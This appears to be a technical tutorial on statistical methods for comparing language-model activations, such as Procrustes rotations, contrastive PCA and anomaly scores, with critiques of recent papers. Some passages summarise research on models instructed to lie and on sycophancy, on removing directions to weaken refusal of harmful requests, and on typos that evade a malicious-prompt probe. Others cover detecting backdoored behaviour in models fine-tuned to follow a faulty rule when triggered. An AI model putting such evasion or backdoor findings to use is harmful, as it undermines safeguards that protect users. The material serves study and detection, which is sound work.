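Even a large and reliable rotation is ambiguous, because an exchange of variances between two axes can look like a quarter turn. The two can be distinguished with paired data, which record the same item before and after the shift. An item at (1, 2) from the mean moves to (−2, 1) under a quarter turn, but to (2, 1) if the first coordinate doubles and the second halves. Without pairs, many rotations and reflections also fit the data equally well. A normally distributed cloud looks the same when any of its principal axes is reversed, so with 50 distinct variances, about 10¹⁵ orthogonal maps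 take one covariance matrix to the other. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) mentions methods that infer the pairs from the data, but these can only work if the clouds have irregular shapes that fit together in just one way.

A rotation about the origin also moves the mean, from μ_A to Qμ_A. Since

$$Qa = Q(a-\mu_A) + Q\mu_A,$$

it is the same as rotating the cloud about its own mean and then translating it by δ = (Q − I)μ_A. For the quarter turn of the square about the origin, δ is (−3, 3), and an analyst who computed nothing else would report a displacement of length 4.2. Subtracting the means first recovers the same Q wherever the centre of rotation was. Comparing Qμ_A with μ_B then shows whether it was the origin.

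### Orthogonal Procrustes

The standard way to find Q is called orthogonal Procrustes:

1. Split the pairs into a fitting set and a held-out set, keeping pairs from the same prompt together.
2. Subtract from each activation the mean of its condition, computed on the fitting set.
3. Form the cross-covariance matrix of the fitting pairs.
4. Take its singular value decomposition, USVᵀ, and multiply the two orthogonal factors to get Q.
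5. Use Q and the two means to predict the held-out activations in B, and measure the error.

In formulas, steps 3 and 4 are

$$M = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n (b_i-\mu_B)(a_i-\mu_A)^\top = USV^\top, \qquad Q = UV^\top .$$

This choice minimises the average squared error on the fitting pairs, which for any orthogonal Q equals

$$\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_A + \operatorname{tr}\Sigma_B - 2\operatorname{tr}(Q^\top M).$$

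Only the last term depends on Q. It contains the singular values, each multiplied by a diagonal entry of the orthogonal matrix VᵀQᵀU. No entry of an orthogonal matrix exceeds 1, and Q = UVᵀ makes every diagonal entry 1.

For the last step, *Physically Organized Latent Spaces in Unsupervised Autoencoders* (2026) gives a normalised error:

$$E = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_i\lVert b_i-\hat b_i\rVert^2}{\sum_i\lVert b_i-\mu_B\rVert^2}}, \qquad \hat b_i = Q(a_i-\mu_A)+\mu_B .$$

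It is 0 for a perfect prediction and 1 for always predicting the mean. If the pairs are unrelated and the clouds equally spread out, it is about 1.41, which is worse than predicting the mean. The fitted Q may also be a reflection, which has determinant −1. In that case, reversing the sign of the last column of U and recomputing Q gives the best proper rotation.

Procrustes returns a Q whether or not a rotation took place, so its error needs to be compared with the errors of both simpler maps and more flexible ones. The next table compares these errors for the changes of the square. Each entry is the average squared error left after the best fit of that type, and every fit includes a translation.

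| Actual change | Translation only | With rotation | With rotation and one scale factor | Unconstrained affine map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation by (0, 2) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Variance from 1 to 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Correlation from 0 to 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Scaling by 1.1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| Rotation about the mean | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The change of correlation is easily mistaken for a rotation. Procrustes finds a rotation of 27 degrees that halves the error, although the actual change was a shear. An affine map removes the remaining error of 0.42, which shows that a rotation does not fully describe the change. In real data, the affine map has so many free parameters that it always has the lowest error on the pairs used for fitting, so the comparison has to use held-out pairs. A common rotation is a good description if its held-out error is clearly lower than the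 translation's and not clearly higher than the affine map's.

Skipping the second step is a common mistake. Without centring, the pure translation of the square by (0, 2) gives a fitted rotation of 29 degrees.

### Fewer pairs than dimensions

After centring, n pairs span at most n − 1 directions. If d is larger than that, some singular values of M are zero, the corresponding columns of U and V are arbitrary, and the data do not determine what Q does in the remaining directions. Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Fair Fact-Checking* that 750 pairs with d = 4,096 leave 3,347 directions free, and that the equally good maps form a family with about 5.6 million parameters.

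When there are far fewer pairs than dimensions, a good fit on the pairs used for fitting is not evidence of a rotation. For example, a hundred unrelated activations from a round cloud in 4,096 dimensions have nearly the same length and are nearly perpendicular to each other. The same is true of another hundred, so some rotation carries the first set almost exactly onto the second, however they are paired. Projecting both conditions onto a few dozen principal components of the pooled, centred data avoids this problem, provided there are many more pairs than components.

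In *Rotate2Think*, Sharma, Pal and Zouaq (2026) fitted a rotation using very few pairs of vectors. Each pair came from one problem and consisted of the last layer's average activation over the prompt and its average over the model's reasoning. The prompt vectors and the reasoning vectors each form a narrow cone, with a cosine similarity of about 0.93 between a vector and the mean of its own set. The two means have a similarity of only 0.66, an angle of 49 degrees. The researchers fitted a centred Procrustes map from the prompt vectors to the reasoning vectors and inserted the predicted vector where the reasoning starts. Accuracy rose in 30 of 32 combinations of model, mode and benchmark.

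The angle between the cones is the reason given for fitting a rotation, but in a centred fit the translation accounts for that angle, and Q describes only the scatter within the cones. The predictions have a cosine similarity above 0.96 with the true vectors, but predicting the mean every time would give about 0.93, and the paper reports no translation-only fit for comparison. Q is estimated from at most 30 solved problems from each of three or four datasets, and according to the paper's appendix, from only one averaged pair per dataset. The accuracy gains are also weak evidence for the rotation, since 10 of the 16 gains on competition mathematics are each one problem out of 30. The vector may well help, but these results do not show that the rotation is the reason.

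### RoSh and the language gap

Ahmad and colleagues used Procrustes on a larger scale, to find out why language models judge facts better in English than in other languages. They gave eight models with 3 to 70 billion parameters 1,500 true or false claims, each in eight languages, and scored every claim by how strongly the model favored TRUE over FALSE as its next token. The AUROC averaged 0.870 in English and 0.823 in the other languages. The worst case was Arabic in Llama 3.2 3B, at 0.523 versus 0.857 in English. A linear probe on that model's Arabic activations still reached 0.871, so the activations contained the information but the model did not use it in its answers.

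Their hypothesis was that activations for other languages are rotated relative to those for English, which the later layers can read. Their method, RoSh (for rotation and shift), replaces the activation x at the token just before the answer with

$$Q(x-\mu_{\text{other}}) + \mu_{\text{English}}$$

at up to three layers. They fitted the maps on 750 claims and tested them on the other 750. Fitting Q requires only translated pairs, but the search for the best layers also used the truth labels of the fitting claims.

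They illustrate the idea with four claims in three dimensions, in a model whose answer depends only on the first coordinate.

| Claim | English | Arabic | Arabic minus its mean | After the rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | (2, 1, 0) | (4, 7, 0) | (−1, 2, 0) | (2, 1, 0) |
| True | (2, −1, 0) | (6, 7, 0) | (1, 2, 0) | (2, −1, 0) |
| False | (−2, 1, 0) | (4, 3, 0) | (−1, −2, 0) | (−2, 1, 0) |
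| False | (−2, −1, 0) | (6, 3, 0) | (1, −2, 0) | (−2, −1, 0) |

In Arabic, the first coordinate is 4 or 6 for true and false claims alike, so the model can only guess, although the second coordinate separates them perfectly. Subtracting the mean (5, 5, 0) does not help, because it leaves the first coordinate at −1 or 1 in both groups. The cross-covariance matrix and the map are

$$M = \begin{pmatrix}0&4&0\\-1&0&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad Q = \begin{pmatrix}0&1&0\\-1&0&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

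The English mean is zero, so Q alone completes the correction. The singular values of M are 4, 1 and 0, and because the third is zero, the last entry of Q could equally be −1. An unconstrained least-squares map would have 0 in that entry, which would give the same result for these four claims but would set the third coordinate of a new claim to zero.

In the real models, RoSh raised the AUROC in 51 of 56 combinations of model and language. For Arabic in Llama 3.2 3B, the AUROC rose from 0.523 to 0.841. The average gap to English fell from 0.046 to 0.011. The two smallest models accounted for about two thirds of the total gain. The next table shows results from a set of control runs, averaged over all models and the seven non-English languages. These results differ slightly from the main ones.

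| Change to the activations | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.820 |
| Shift and rotation (RoSh) | 0.853 |
| Rotation only | 0.844 |
| Shift only | 0.834 |
| Random shift of the same length | 0.819 |
| Correct map at the wrong layer | 0.793 |
| Unconstrained linear map | 0.786 |
| Random rotation | 0.658 |
| Map fitted to scrambled pairs | 0.621 |

The shift alone achieves 43% of the gain and the rotation alone 74%. These add up to more than 100% because their effects partly overlap. If the answer were a linear function of the corrected activation, a shift would change every claim's score by the same amount and leave the AUROC unchanged, so the shift's effect must come from the non-linear layers between the activation and the answer.

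For the scrambled control, Ahmad and colleagues paired each claim with the English version of another claim chosen at random before fitting. Scrambling leaves the mean and covariance of both clouds unchanged, so the drop to 0.621 shows that the rotation depends on which claim corresponds to which, and that matching the clouds as wholes is not enough to find it. The evidence is strong even though each model had only three scrambled fits. If pairing made no difference and the models were independent, the correct fit would beat all three scrambled fits in all eight models about once in 65,000 times.

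The control does not prove that the languages differ by a rotation, because any sensible map fitted to correct pairs should beat one fitted to wrong pairs, and even the unconstrained map does. The comparison with the shift alone is more informative, and there the rotation adds 0.019. The study measures only the model's verdicts, so its results show that the rotation is useful but not how much of the difference between two languages it explains.

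Ahmad and colleagues attribute the unconstrained map's failure to fitting it on 750 pairs in thousands of dimensions. The map deletes the part of a new activation that lies outside the directions spanned by the fitting claims, but that part is at most 1.7% of the squared length, so most of the damage must come from how the map distorts the other directions. They used a fixed, light penalty on large weights, and a stronger penalty might have produced a better map. The result therefore shows that the orthogonality constraint protects against overfitting, but not that the true relation is orthogonal.

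The same 1.7% explains why the undetermined part of Q did little harm, though it probably also helps that the claims come from only 18 sentence templates. In two models, refitting Q as the optimal rotation closest to the identity changed the AUROC by less than 0.001. But the matrix itself changed a great deal. In Llama 3.2 3B, its average Frobenius distance from the identity fell from 76.5 to 38.7, compared with 78.4 for a random rotation, and 12 of that model's 21 original maps had been reflections. With fewer pairs than dimensions, an analyst should not interpret the overall size of a fitted rotation or whether it is a reflection.

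Because the map is invertible, it cannot add or remove information about a claim's truth. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the model already had the information it needed, but in a form that its later layers use poorly. They do not identify which part of the later computation fails, or why the other languages have a different orientation. Information about truth was also somewhat less recoverable with probes outside English, by 0.026 AUROC, and no rotation can restore that loss.

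Tokenization errors can also corrupt paired prompts. In their study, one model's tokenizer initially dropped all non-Latin script, so every Arabic, Chinese and Russian prompt was empty. Decoding each prompt's tokens and comparing the result with the original text catches such errors.

### Separately trained models

In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) fitted rotations between models that were each trained on a single language. Their main experiment used nine small models with 768-dimensional activations. For each pair of languages they had about 5,000 parallel sentences and used 80% of them for fitting, so there were more sentence pairs than dimensions. They scored each map by its squared error and by how often the activation nearest to the mapped one, by cosine similarity, belonged to the correct translation.

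| Map | Correct translation found | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 2.258 |
| Rotation | 88.7% | 0.689 |
| Unconstrained affine map | 81.4% | 0.439 |
| Small neural network | 80.9% | 0.456 |

The rotation is best at finding translations, perhaps because it preserves angles, as Zhou and colleagues suggest. But the affine map has a 36% lower error on held-out sentences, so the models differ by more than a rotation. Some of that advantage may come from the affine map's constant offset, since they fitted the rotation without centring the data.

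They also tested whether a model can use the rotated activations. In the German model, they replaced the activations at a country's name with the English model's rotated activations for another country. This raised the probability of the other country's capital in 85% of cases, compared with 98% when the replacement came from the German model itself. Random vectors with the mean and covariance of the English activations raised it about half the time, as expected by chance. This is good evidence that the rotation preserves information about the country in a form the German model can use, although the score counts even small rises in probability that did not change the model's answer.

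The representations of two separately trained models may differ by more than a rotation. According to *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026), the training objective determines representations only up to an invertible linear map. Normalisation layers fix the angles within each model, but they do not make those angles agree between models. In the paper's experiments, a rotation achieved 81–92% of the steering effect of the best linear map.

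Some methods fit the rotation after whitening, a linear change of coordinates that turns a cloud's covariance matrix into the identity. *StateBridge* (2026), for example, fits a rotation that preserves all distances between whitened activations. But if an analyst whitens each condition separately, the full map between the original activations can also change variances and correlations, so a good fit is no longer evidence that the original cloud rotated as a whole.

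### Concept directions that turn between layers

In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) studied how language models represent the truth of a statement when told to lie. At each layer of Llama 3.1 8B, they subtracted the mean activation for false statements from the mean for true ones, once with the model told to be honest and once with it told to lie. The two directions were roughly parallel when they first became distinct, perpendicular some layers later, and nearly opposite towards the end.

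They scored this by the largest drop in cosine similarity from any layer in the first half of the network to any layer in the second half. The maximum possible score is 2. To estimate how large a drop could arise by chance, they shuffled the truth labels within each prompt 10,000 times and recomputed the score each time.

| Task | Average score | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Lying | 1.447 | < 0.0001 |
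| Left and right from another person's viewpoint | 1.402 | < 0.0001 |
| Sycophancy | 1.162 | 0.632 |
| Hallucination (meant as a negative control) | 0.881 | 0.0003 |

Yang and colleagues count sycophancy among the tasks that show rotation and hallucination as one that does not, but their own test results suggest the opposite for both. Sycophancy's score of 1.162 is the maximum over 256 pairs of layers, and shuffled labels produce a score at least that high more than half the time. Hallucination has a low p-value, but this is weak evidence of rotation because, as they note, its activations form curves that a single direction describes poorly.

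A right angle between two concept directions is also weak evidence of a rotation. Ahmad and colleagues point out that the cosine similarity of two random directions in 4,096 dimensions has a standard deviation of 0.016, so two directions that are mostly noise will look perpendicular. They dropped an earlier explanation of the language gap for this reason.

The result for lying is clear, but it does not require a rotation of the cloud. Suppose one coordinate represents whether the statement is true and another represents the answer that the model is about to give. The difference between true and false statements is then (t, r) under honesty and (t, −r) under lying, because a liar's answers are reversed. The cosine similarity is

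$$\frac{t^2-r^2}{t^2+r^2}.$$

The cosine is 1 in early layers, where the model has not yet computed an answer and r is zero. It passes through 0 when the two coordinates are equally strong and approaches −1 as the answer coordinate becomes much larger than the other. The direction turns by 180 degrees because one coordinate shrinks while the other grows. Fitting Q to the activations of the same statements in both conditions, and testing it on new statements, would show whether the rest of the cloud also rotated.

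Consistent with this account, the score was lower when the model failed to lie (1.030) than when it succeeded (1.448), though the failures came from only six prompts. Yang and colleagues also copied the outputs of a few attention heads from lying runs into honest ones, which changed both the answers and the rotation. They take this as a sign of a common cause, not as proof that the rotation produces the lie.

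### Typos and pointwise angles

David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, measured how far a typo rotates a single activation. They replaced one letter of a word with an adjacent one on the keyboard and compared the activations at that word with those for the correct spelling. In three language models, the average angle between the two was 43 to 56 degrees, depending on model and layer, while the norm hardly changed. At constant norm, a rotation of 50 degrees moves an activation by 85% of its norm.

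Angles like these, however large or uniform, are not evidence for or against a common rotation. Suppose every typo added its own random vector, perpendicular to the activation and equally long, and something then restored the norm. Every activation would turn by exactly 45 degrees, but a map fitted to some of the pairs could not predict the others. Conversely, a common rotation can turn different activations by different angles. A quarter turn in the first two of three coordinates turns (1, 0, 0) by 90 degrees and (1, 0, 1) by 60, and leaves (0, 0, 1) unchanged. The test is again to fit a Procrustes map to some pairs and see whether it predicts held-out ones. David and colleagues did not fit such a map, and they leave even the simpler question of whether typos shift activations along a common direction to future work.

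The angles still matter in practice. A linear probe applied to the last token of the user's message in Llama 3.1 8B detected 97.4% of malicious prompts at a 1% false-positive rate. It detected 85.4% when the messages had about three small typos each, mostly near the end.

Judging the size of an angle also requires a reference angle from the same token position. In the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the activations for two different prompts are 34.6 degrees apart on average at the end of the message. A typo turns the activation by 43 to 56 degrees at the misspelled word, but the model has received a different token there, so this angle is not comparable with the 34.6 degrees. Ten tokens later, at the end of the message, the same kind of typo turns the activation by only 4.7 degrees.

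## Finding the directions that changed and scoring single inputs

A significant permutation test shows that two covariance matrices differ, but it doesn't identify the directions in which they differ. Finding those directions requires a rule for ranking them, and reasonable rules can give different rankings. The directions can also be used to score how much a single new activation resembles condition B.

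### Difference, contrastive PCA and ratio

The simplest rule ranks a unit vector v by the variance it has gained,

$$v^\top(\Sigma_B-\Sigma_A)\,v .$$

The best v is the leading eigenvector of ΔΣ, the matrix that Avitan and colleagues used to locate what survives LEACE. Contrastive PCA puts a weight α on the baseline:

$$v^\top(\Sigma_B-\alpha\,\Sigma_A)\,v .$$

With α = 0 this is ordinary PCA on B, and with α = 1 it is the plain difference. Hawke, Zhang and colleagues note in *Contrastive Dimension Reduction* (2025) that as α grows, the result approaches the direction in which the baseline varies least.

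The remaining rule maximises the ratio of the variances:

$$\lambda(v)=\frac{v^\top\Sigma_B\,v}{v^\top\Sigma_A\,v}, \qquad \Sigma_B\,v=\lambda\,\Sigma_A\,v .$$

The equation on the right is a generalised eigenvalue problem, and its largest λ is the largest ratio. Whitening gives the same answer. Multiplying every centred activation by Σ_A^(−1/2) turns the baseline covariance into the identity matrix, so ordinary PCA on the whitened activations of B finds the directions with the highest ratios.

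The table applies the three rules to a cloud whose axes have variances (100, 1, 1) in A and (110, 3, 1) in B.

| | First axis | Second axis | Third axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance in A | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| Variance in B | 110 | 3 | 1 |
| Difference | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Contrastive PCA, α = 1.1 | 0 | 1.9 | −0.1 |
| Ratio | 1.1 | 3 | 1 |

The difference in variance is largest on the first axis, and the ratio is largest on the second. The difference is the right measure when the absolute amount matters, such as when explaining a rise in the average squared norm. The first axis accounts for 10 of the total increase of 12 in variance. The ratio is the right measure for telling the conditions apart. If the clouds are normally distributed with equal means, the best rule using only the second axis identifies the condition correctly for 63% of activations, compared with 51% for the best rule using only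 the first. Neither measure shows which axis affects the model's output, because a later layer can apply large weights to a low-variance direction.

The choice should also match the distance that revealed the change. The squared Frobenius norm of ΔΣ is the sum of its squared eigenvalues, and the first axis contributes 96% of it here. The covariance term of the KL divergence is

$$\tfrac12\sum_i\big(\lambda_i-1-\log\lambda_i\big),$$

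and the second axis contributes more than 99% of that.

Contrastive PCA lies between the two, and its result depends on α. In the example, the leading direction switches from the first axis to the second when α passes 1.08. A very large α can make contrastive PCA return an axis on which nothing changed. If a fourth axis has a variance of 0.01 in both conditions, then at α = 100 it scores −0.99 and the second axis scores −97, so the method returns the fourth axis. Hawke and colleagues describe a symmetric version without α, which divides the difference between the two variances by their sum. For a single direction this is (λ − 1)/(λ + 1), so it ranks directions exactly as the ratio does, on a scale from −1 to 1.

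The ratio also accounts for correlations in the baseline. Suppose two coordinates have variance 1 and correlation 0.9 in A, and that in B the variance of the first rises to 1.5 while the covariance stays at 0.9. The difference matrix has one non-zero eigenvalue, 0.5, along (1, 0). The ratio is largest along (1, −0.9), where it reaches 3.6, because subtracting 0.9 times the second coordinate removes most of the first coordinate's variation in A.

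This v is a set of weights for reading the change, like those of a linear probe. The activations spread out in the direction Σ_A v, which here is the first axis again, so Σ_A v is the vector to compare with the decoder columns of an SAE.

In *Invariant Features in Language Models*, Dasgupta, Tanvir and Zhong (2026) use the ratio to find directions along which a change in a prompt's meaning moves the activation a lot but a paraphrase moves it little. These directions are generalised eigenvectors, which are usually not perpendicular to each other, so Dasgupta et al. convert them to perpendicular unit vectors before projecting activations onto them.

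### Small samples, lost variance and split halves

Because the ratio divides by the baseline variance, small errors in small baseline variances can change it greatly. For two samples from the same 50-dimensional normal distribution, the largest ratio predicted by random matrix theory is about 14 with 100 activations per condition, 1.9 with 1,000 and 1.2 with 10,000. With fewer activations than dimensions, some baseline variances are exactly zero and the ratio has no upper limit.

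Dasgupta and colleagues had far fewer paraphrases than dimensions, and they added a small multiple of the identity matrix to the denominator. An analyst comparing two conditions should add the same amount to both matrices. If the analyst adds 0.1 only to the denominator, the third axis in the example gets a ratio of 0.91 and seems to have lost variance.

Shrinkage towards a round matrix has a similar effect. With 100 activations per condition, a shrinkage weight of 0.5 on both matrices reduces the largest ratio that arises by chance from 14 to at most 3.6. But it also reduces a true ratio of 3 to 2, so it is best to choose the directions with shrunken matrices and then measure their ratios without shrinkage, on activations that were not used to choose them.

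A condition can also lose variance in some directions. These directions have negative eigenvalues in the difference and ratios below 1, so one decomposition finds both gains and losses. Ranking by the absolute value of log λ gives a fall in variance from 4 to 1 the same rank as a rise from 1 to 4. Contrastive PCA with a weight other than 1 does not treat gains and losses symmetrically, so finding losses requires a second run with A and B exchanged. An analyst who looks only at the top few components of B will miss the losses.

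Splitting the prompts into random halves tests whether a direction reflects more than sampling noise. The analyst finds the directions on one half, measures their variance ratios on the other, and checks whether both halves give similar directions. When nothing has changed, a direction with a fitted ratio of 14 has a held-out ratio close to 1. Individual eigenvectors are unstable when their eigenvalues are nearly equal, so it is better to compare the subspaces they span, using principal angles. A direction can pass these checks and still reflect a difference in prompt length or topic between the conditions, because that difference would appear in both halves.

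### Base and aligned models

*SKIN-DEEP* (Lee, Lee et al., 2026) used contrastive PCA to study the effects of safety training. It compared a base model with the same model after training to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. It ran both models on 500 harmful requests and 500 benign instructions of matched length, and looked for directions in which activations varied much more after the training.

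A change in a group's mean can change the overall variance. If two equally large groups of prompts have centres a distance g apart, the gap adds g²/4 to the variance along the line between them. A model that learns to represent harmful and benign requests differently will therefore gain variance along that line, even if neither group spreads out. In four main models, the centres of the two groups were 2.7 to 3.2 standard deviations apart along the contrastive direction, measured on held-out prompts. At a distance of 3, the gap accounts for 69% of the variance along that direction.

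These held-out results show that the direction separates harmful from benign prompts in the aligned model, but not that its variance grew during training. The researchers chose α = 100 because it best classified harmful and benign prompts. With this weight, a direction scores above zero only if its variance in the aligned model is more than 100 times its variance in the base model. Because there are only 1,000 prompts and d = 4,096, more than 3,000 directions have no variance in the base sample. The leading direction probably lies mostly among these. Measuring its variance in both models on new prompts would show whether training increased it.

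Lee and colleagues tested whether the directions affect behaviour by removing one at a time from the activations at one layer while the model wrote its answer. They compared the effect of removing the leading contrastive direction with that of removing the aligned model's first principal component, a random direction, or the mean refusal direction, which is the average activation for harmful requests minus the average for benign ones. The table shows how many of 100 harmful requests each model refused. An asterisk marks a decrease for which the 95% confidence intervals before and after removal do not overlap.

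| Model | No removal | First principal component | Contrastive direction | Mean refusal direction | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14 | 2* | 17 | 14 | 14 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 86 | 84 | 86 | 68* | 86 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 31 | 8* | 9* | 13* | 28 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 22 | 17 | 11 | 6* | 21 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 4 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 96 | 93 | 96 | 92 | 96 |

Removing the contrastive direction clearly lowers refusal in one of the six models, and removing the mean refusal direction does so in three. So contrastive PCA did not find a direction that controls refusal better than the one found by simple subtraction. The test is not very sensitive, however. Mistral 7B v0.3 refused only four requests before any removal, so its refusals could hardly fall. Removing the contrastive direction halved refusals in SOLAR, and since every removal used the same 100 requests,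 this drop might have been significant in a paired comparison.

The mean refusal direction is closer to the contrastive subspace than to that subspace's leading component. In five of eight models with chat formatting, it was within 20 degrees of the space spanned by the top five contrastive directions. A random direction in 4,096 dimensions would be about 88 degrees from that space. An analyst who tests only the leading component can therefore miss that the subspace nearly contains the mean refusal direction.

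Lee and colleagues also combined their measurements into a fragility score, which is high if the contrastive direction separates the prompts well but lies far from the mean refusal direction. Among the five models that were safe at the start, Gemma had the lowest score. After fine-tuning on 200 harmless examples, Gemma complied with 68% of harmful requests on average, while the other four complied with all of them. This is weak evidence for the score, because two unrelated rankings of five models would put the same model lowest a fifth of the time, and Gemma complied with every request after fine-tuning on 10 to 150 examples.

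### Cleaning a mean difference

Covariance can also improve a mean difference. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem of steering vectors picking up incidental features of their examples. If most of the texts that illustrate a concept are about cooking, the vector will also push the model towards cooking.

Their method, contrastive covariance steering, needs examples of several concepts. It first takes the displacement of the target concept's mean from the average of all the concept means, δ_t = μ_t − μ_G. It then computes a scatter matrix for every concept c around the same common centre:

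$$S_c=\frac1{n_c}\sum_i (x_i-\mu_G)(x_i-\mu_G)^\top=\Sigma_c+\delta_c\delta_c^\top .$$

The next step is contrastive PCA with a weight r on the average scatter of the other concepts. The k leading eigenvectors of

$$S_t - r\,\bar S_{\text{other}}$$

form the columns of a matrix W, and the steering vector is the part of the displacement that lies in their span, v = WWᵀδ_t.

For example, let the first coordinate be the concept and the second the topic. Suppose δ_t = (1, 2), the target's own variances are both 1, and the other concepts have an average scatter of 1 along the first coordinate and 6 along the second. The cosine similarity between the displacement and the topic axis is 0.89. With k = 1, the method reduces this similarity to 0.53 for r = 1 and to 0.16 for r = 3, because the other concepts vary a lot along the topic axis.

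Xenos and colleagues tested this by skewing the mix of topics in the training data. They took ten concepts from Wu and colleagues' AxBench benchmark and sorted the examples into five groups by topic. One training set kept the natural mix of topics, and another of equal size had about 90% of its examples from one group. They scored the steered text from 0 to 2 on expression of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency, and combined the three scores.

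The skewed topics reduced the score by 46% without the projection, from 0.565 to 0.306, but by only 12% with it, to 0.543. Explicitly deleting the known topic direction gave 0.583, so the projection recovered most of the possible gain without any topic labels. The vectors also suggest that the projection helps by removing the topic direction, since their cosine similarity with the planted topic direction was 0.849 without the projection and 0.071 with it.

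The scatter matrix includes δ_tδ_tᵀ, so a concept that only moves the mean still has extra scatter along its own displacement, and the method can keep that direction for this reason alone. The result therefore does not show that the concepts changed the covariance. The method uses the covariance mainly to identify what the other concepts share, similarly to linear discriminant analysis. The planted topic also suits the method because the other concepts cover many topics. This does not apply to a confound that occurs only in the target's examples, such as a peculiar text format, so the projection may not remove it.

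In the main experiments, the method beat six other steering methods in all 12 combinations of three models and four benchmarks. On AxBench it scored 0.78 to 0.86, compared with 0.31 to 0.48 for the ordinary mean difference. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored higher, at 0.97 to 1.05. Xenos and colleagues tuned k and r separately for each concept. With k = 32 and r = 1 for all concepts, the method still beat the other steering methods in 10 of the 12 combinations. They caution that the scatter matrices become unreliable when there are few examples per concept.

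### Scores for a single activation

One activation has no covariance, so no one can say whether "its" variance has changed. An analyst can only ask how well it fits a distribution estimated from many others. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far the activation is from the baseline mean, in units of the baseline's standard deviations:

$$D_A^2(x)=(x-\mu_A)^\top\Sigma_A^{-1}(x-\mu_A).$$

The squared Mahalanobis distance is the squared length of the activation after centring and whitening. With baseline variances of (100, 1, 1), a deviation of 10 along the first axis gives 1, and a deviation of 3 along the second gives 9.

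The distance needs no data from B, but it weights all whitened directions equally, so variation in the other directions can hide a change in a few. In 50 dimensions, D² for normally distributed baseline activations has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. If the variance along one direction triples, the mean rises only to 52, and the AUROC for telling B from A is about 0.55. The squared deviation along that direction alone would give 0.67. If B has less variance than A, its activations tend to lie closer to the mean, so the distance ranks them as less unusual than A's.

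With a sample from B as well, the analyst can fit a normal distribution to each condition and compare how probable each makes the activation:

$$L(x)=\tfrac12\Big[D_A^2(x)-D_B^2(x)-\log\frac{\det\Sigma_B}{\det\Sigma_A}\Big].$$

If the means are equal, this likelihood ratio is a weighted sum over the generalised eigenvectors. Writing zᵢ for the whitened coordinate along the i-th of them,

$$L(x)=\tfrac12\sum_i\Big[\Big(1-\frac1{\lambda_i}\Big)z_i^2-\log\lambda_i\Big].$$

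Directions that have not changed get a weight of zero, and those that have lost variance get a negative weight. For normal distributions, no other score separates the conditions better than this one, but it requires good estimates of both covariance matrices.

The quantum entropy score uses less information about B. *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection* (Dong, Hopkins and Li, 2019) introduced it to detect outliers that look normal individually. Suppose an outlier is shifted by 3 standard deviations in one of 1,000 directions. The shift raises its squared distance from the mean from 1,000 to about 1,009, an increase much smaller than that distance's standard deviation of 45. But if 5% of a large sample share this shift, the variance along it rises from 1 to 1.43, which is visible in the covariance matrix.

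For data with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, the score is

$$\tau(x)=(x-\mu)^\top U\,(x-\mu), \qquad U=\frac{\exp(\beta\,\Sigma)}{\operatorname{tr}\exp(\beta\,\Sigma)} .$$

The matrix exponential has the same eigenvectors as Σ and replaces each eigenvalue λ by exp(βλ). At β = 0 every direction has the same weight, and the score is the ordinary squared distance divided by d. As β grows, the weight concentrates on the leading eigenvector, and the ranking becomes almost the same as that of the score *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018) used to find poisoned training data. A moderate β gives weight to several directions, so the score can pick up several groups of outliers that lie along different ones. Dong and colleagues found that intermediate values worked better than either extreme.

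To find directions with excess variance relative to a baseline, the analyst first whitens the data with the baseline covariance, which must be estimated from clean data. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) shows that whitening a mixture of normal and poisoned data with the mixture's own covariance gives every direction the same variance, so PCA finds the poisoned direction only by luck.

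The next table compares the weight on zᵢ² in each of the three scores for different variance ratios. For quantum entropy, the weight is relative to that of an unchanged direction, with β = 1.

| Variance ratio λ | Mahalanobis | Likelihood ratio | Quantum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | −1.5 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 1 | 0.05 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.33 | 7.4 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.45 | 8,100 |

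Quantum entropy gives more weight to directions that gained variance, but it cannot use losses of variance because its weights are always positive. A single direction with a very high variance ratio also dominates the score. Chance alone can produce a ratio of 14 with 100 activations in 50 dimensions, so a small sample needs a smaller β or strong shrinkage.

### Quirky language models

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested these scores in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained one of 16 names such as Alice, and to use a specific faulty rule when it contained one of 16 other names such as Bob. The baseline consisted of easy questions with names from the Alice group. The task was to identify prompts with names from the Bob group among harder questions, whose names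 did not occur in the baseline. The questions covered ten subjects, including five types of arithmetic.

The table gives the AUROC, averaged over subjects. The quantum entropy score and the likelihood ratio used both the baseline and unlabelled activations from the test questions. The local outlier factor compares the density of activations around a point with the density around its neighbours.

| Score | Uses unlabelled test data | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
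|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum entropy | Yes | 0.791 | 0.936 |
| Likelihood ratio | Yes | not reported | 0.828 |
| Local outlier factor | No | 0.762 | 0.846 |
| Mahalanobis distance | No | 0.741 | 0.816 |

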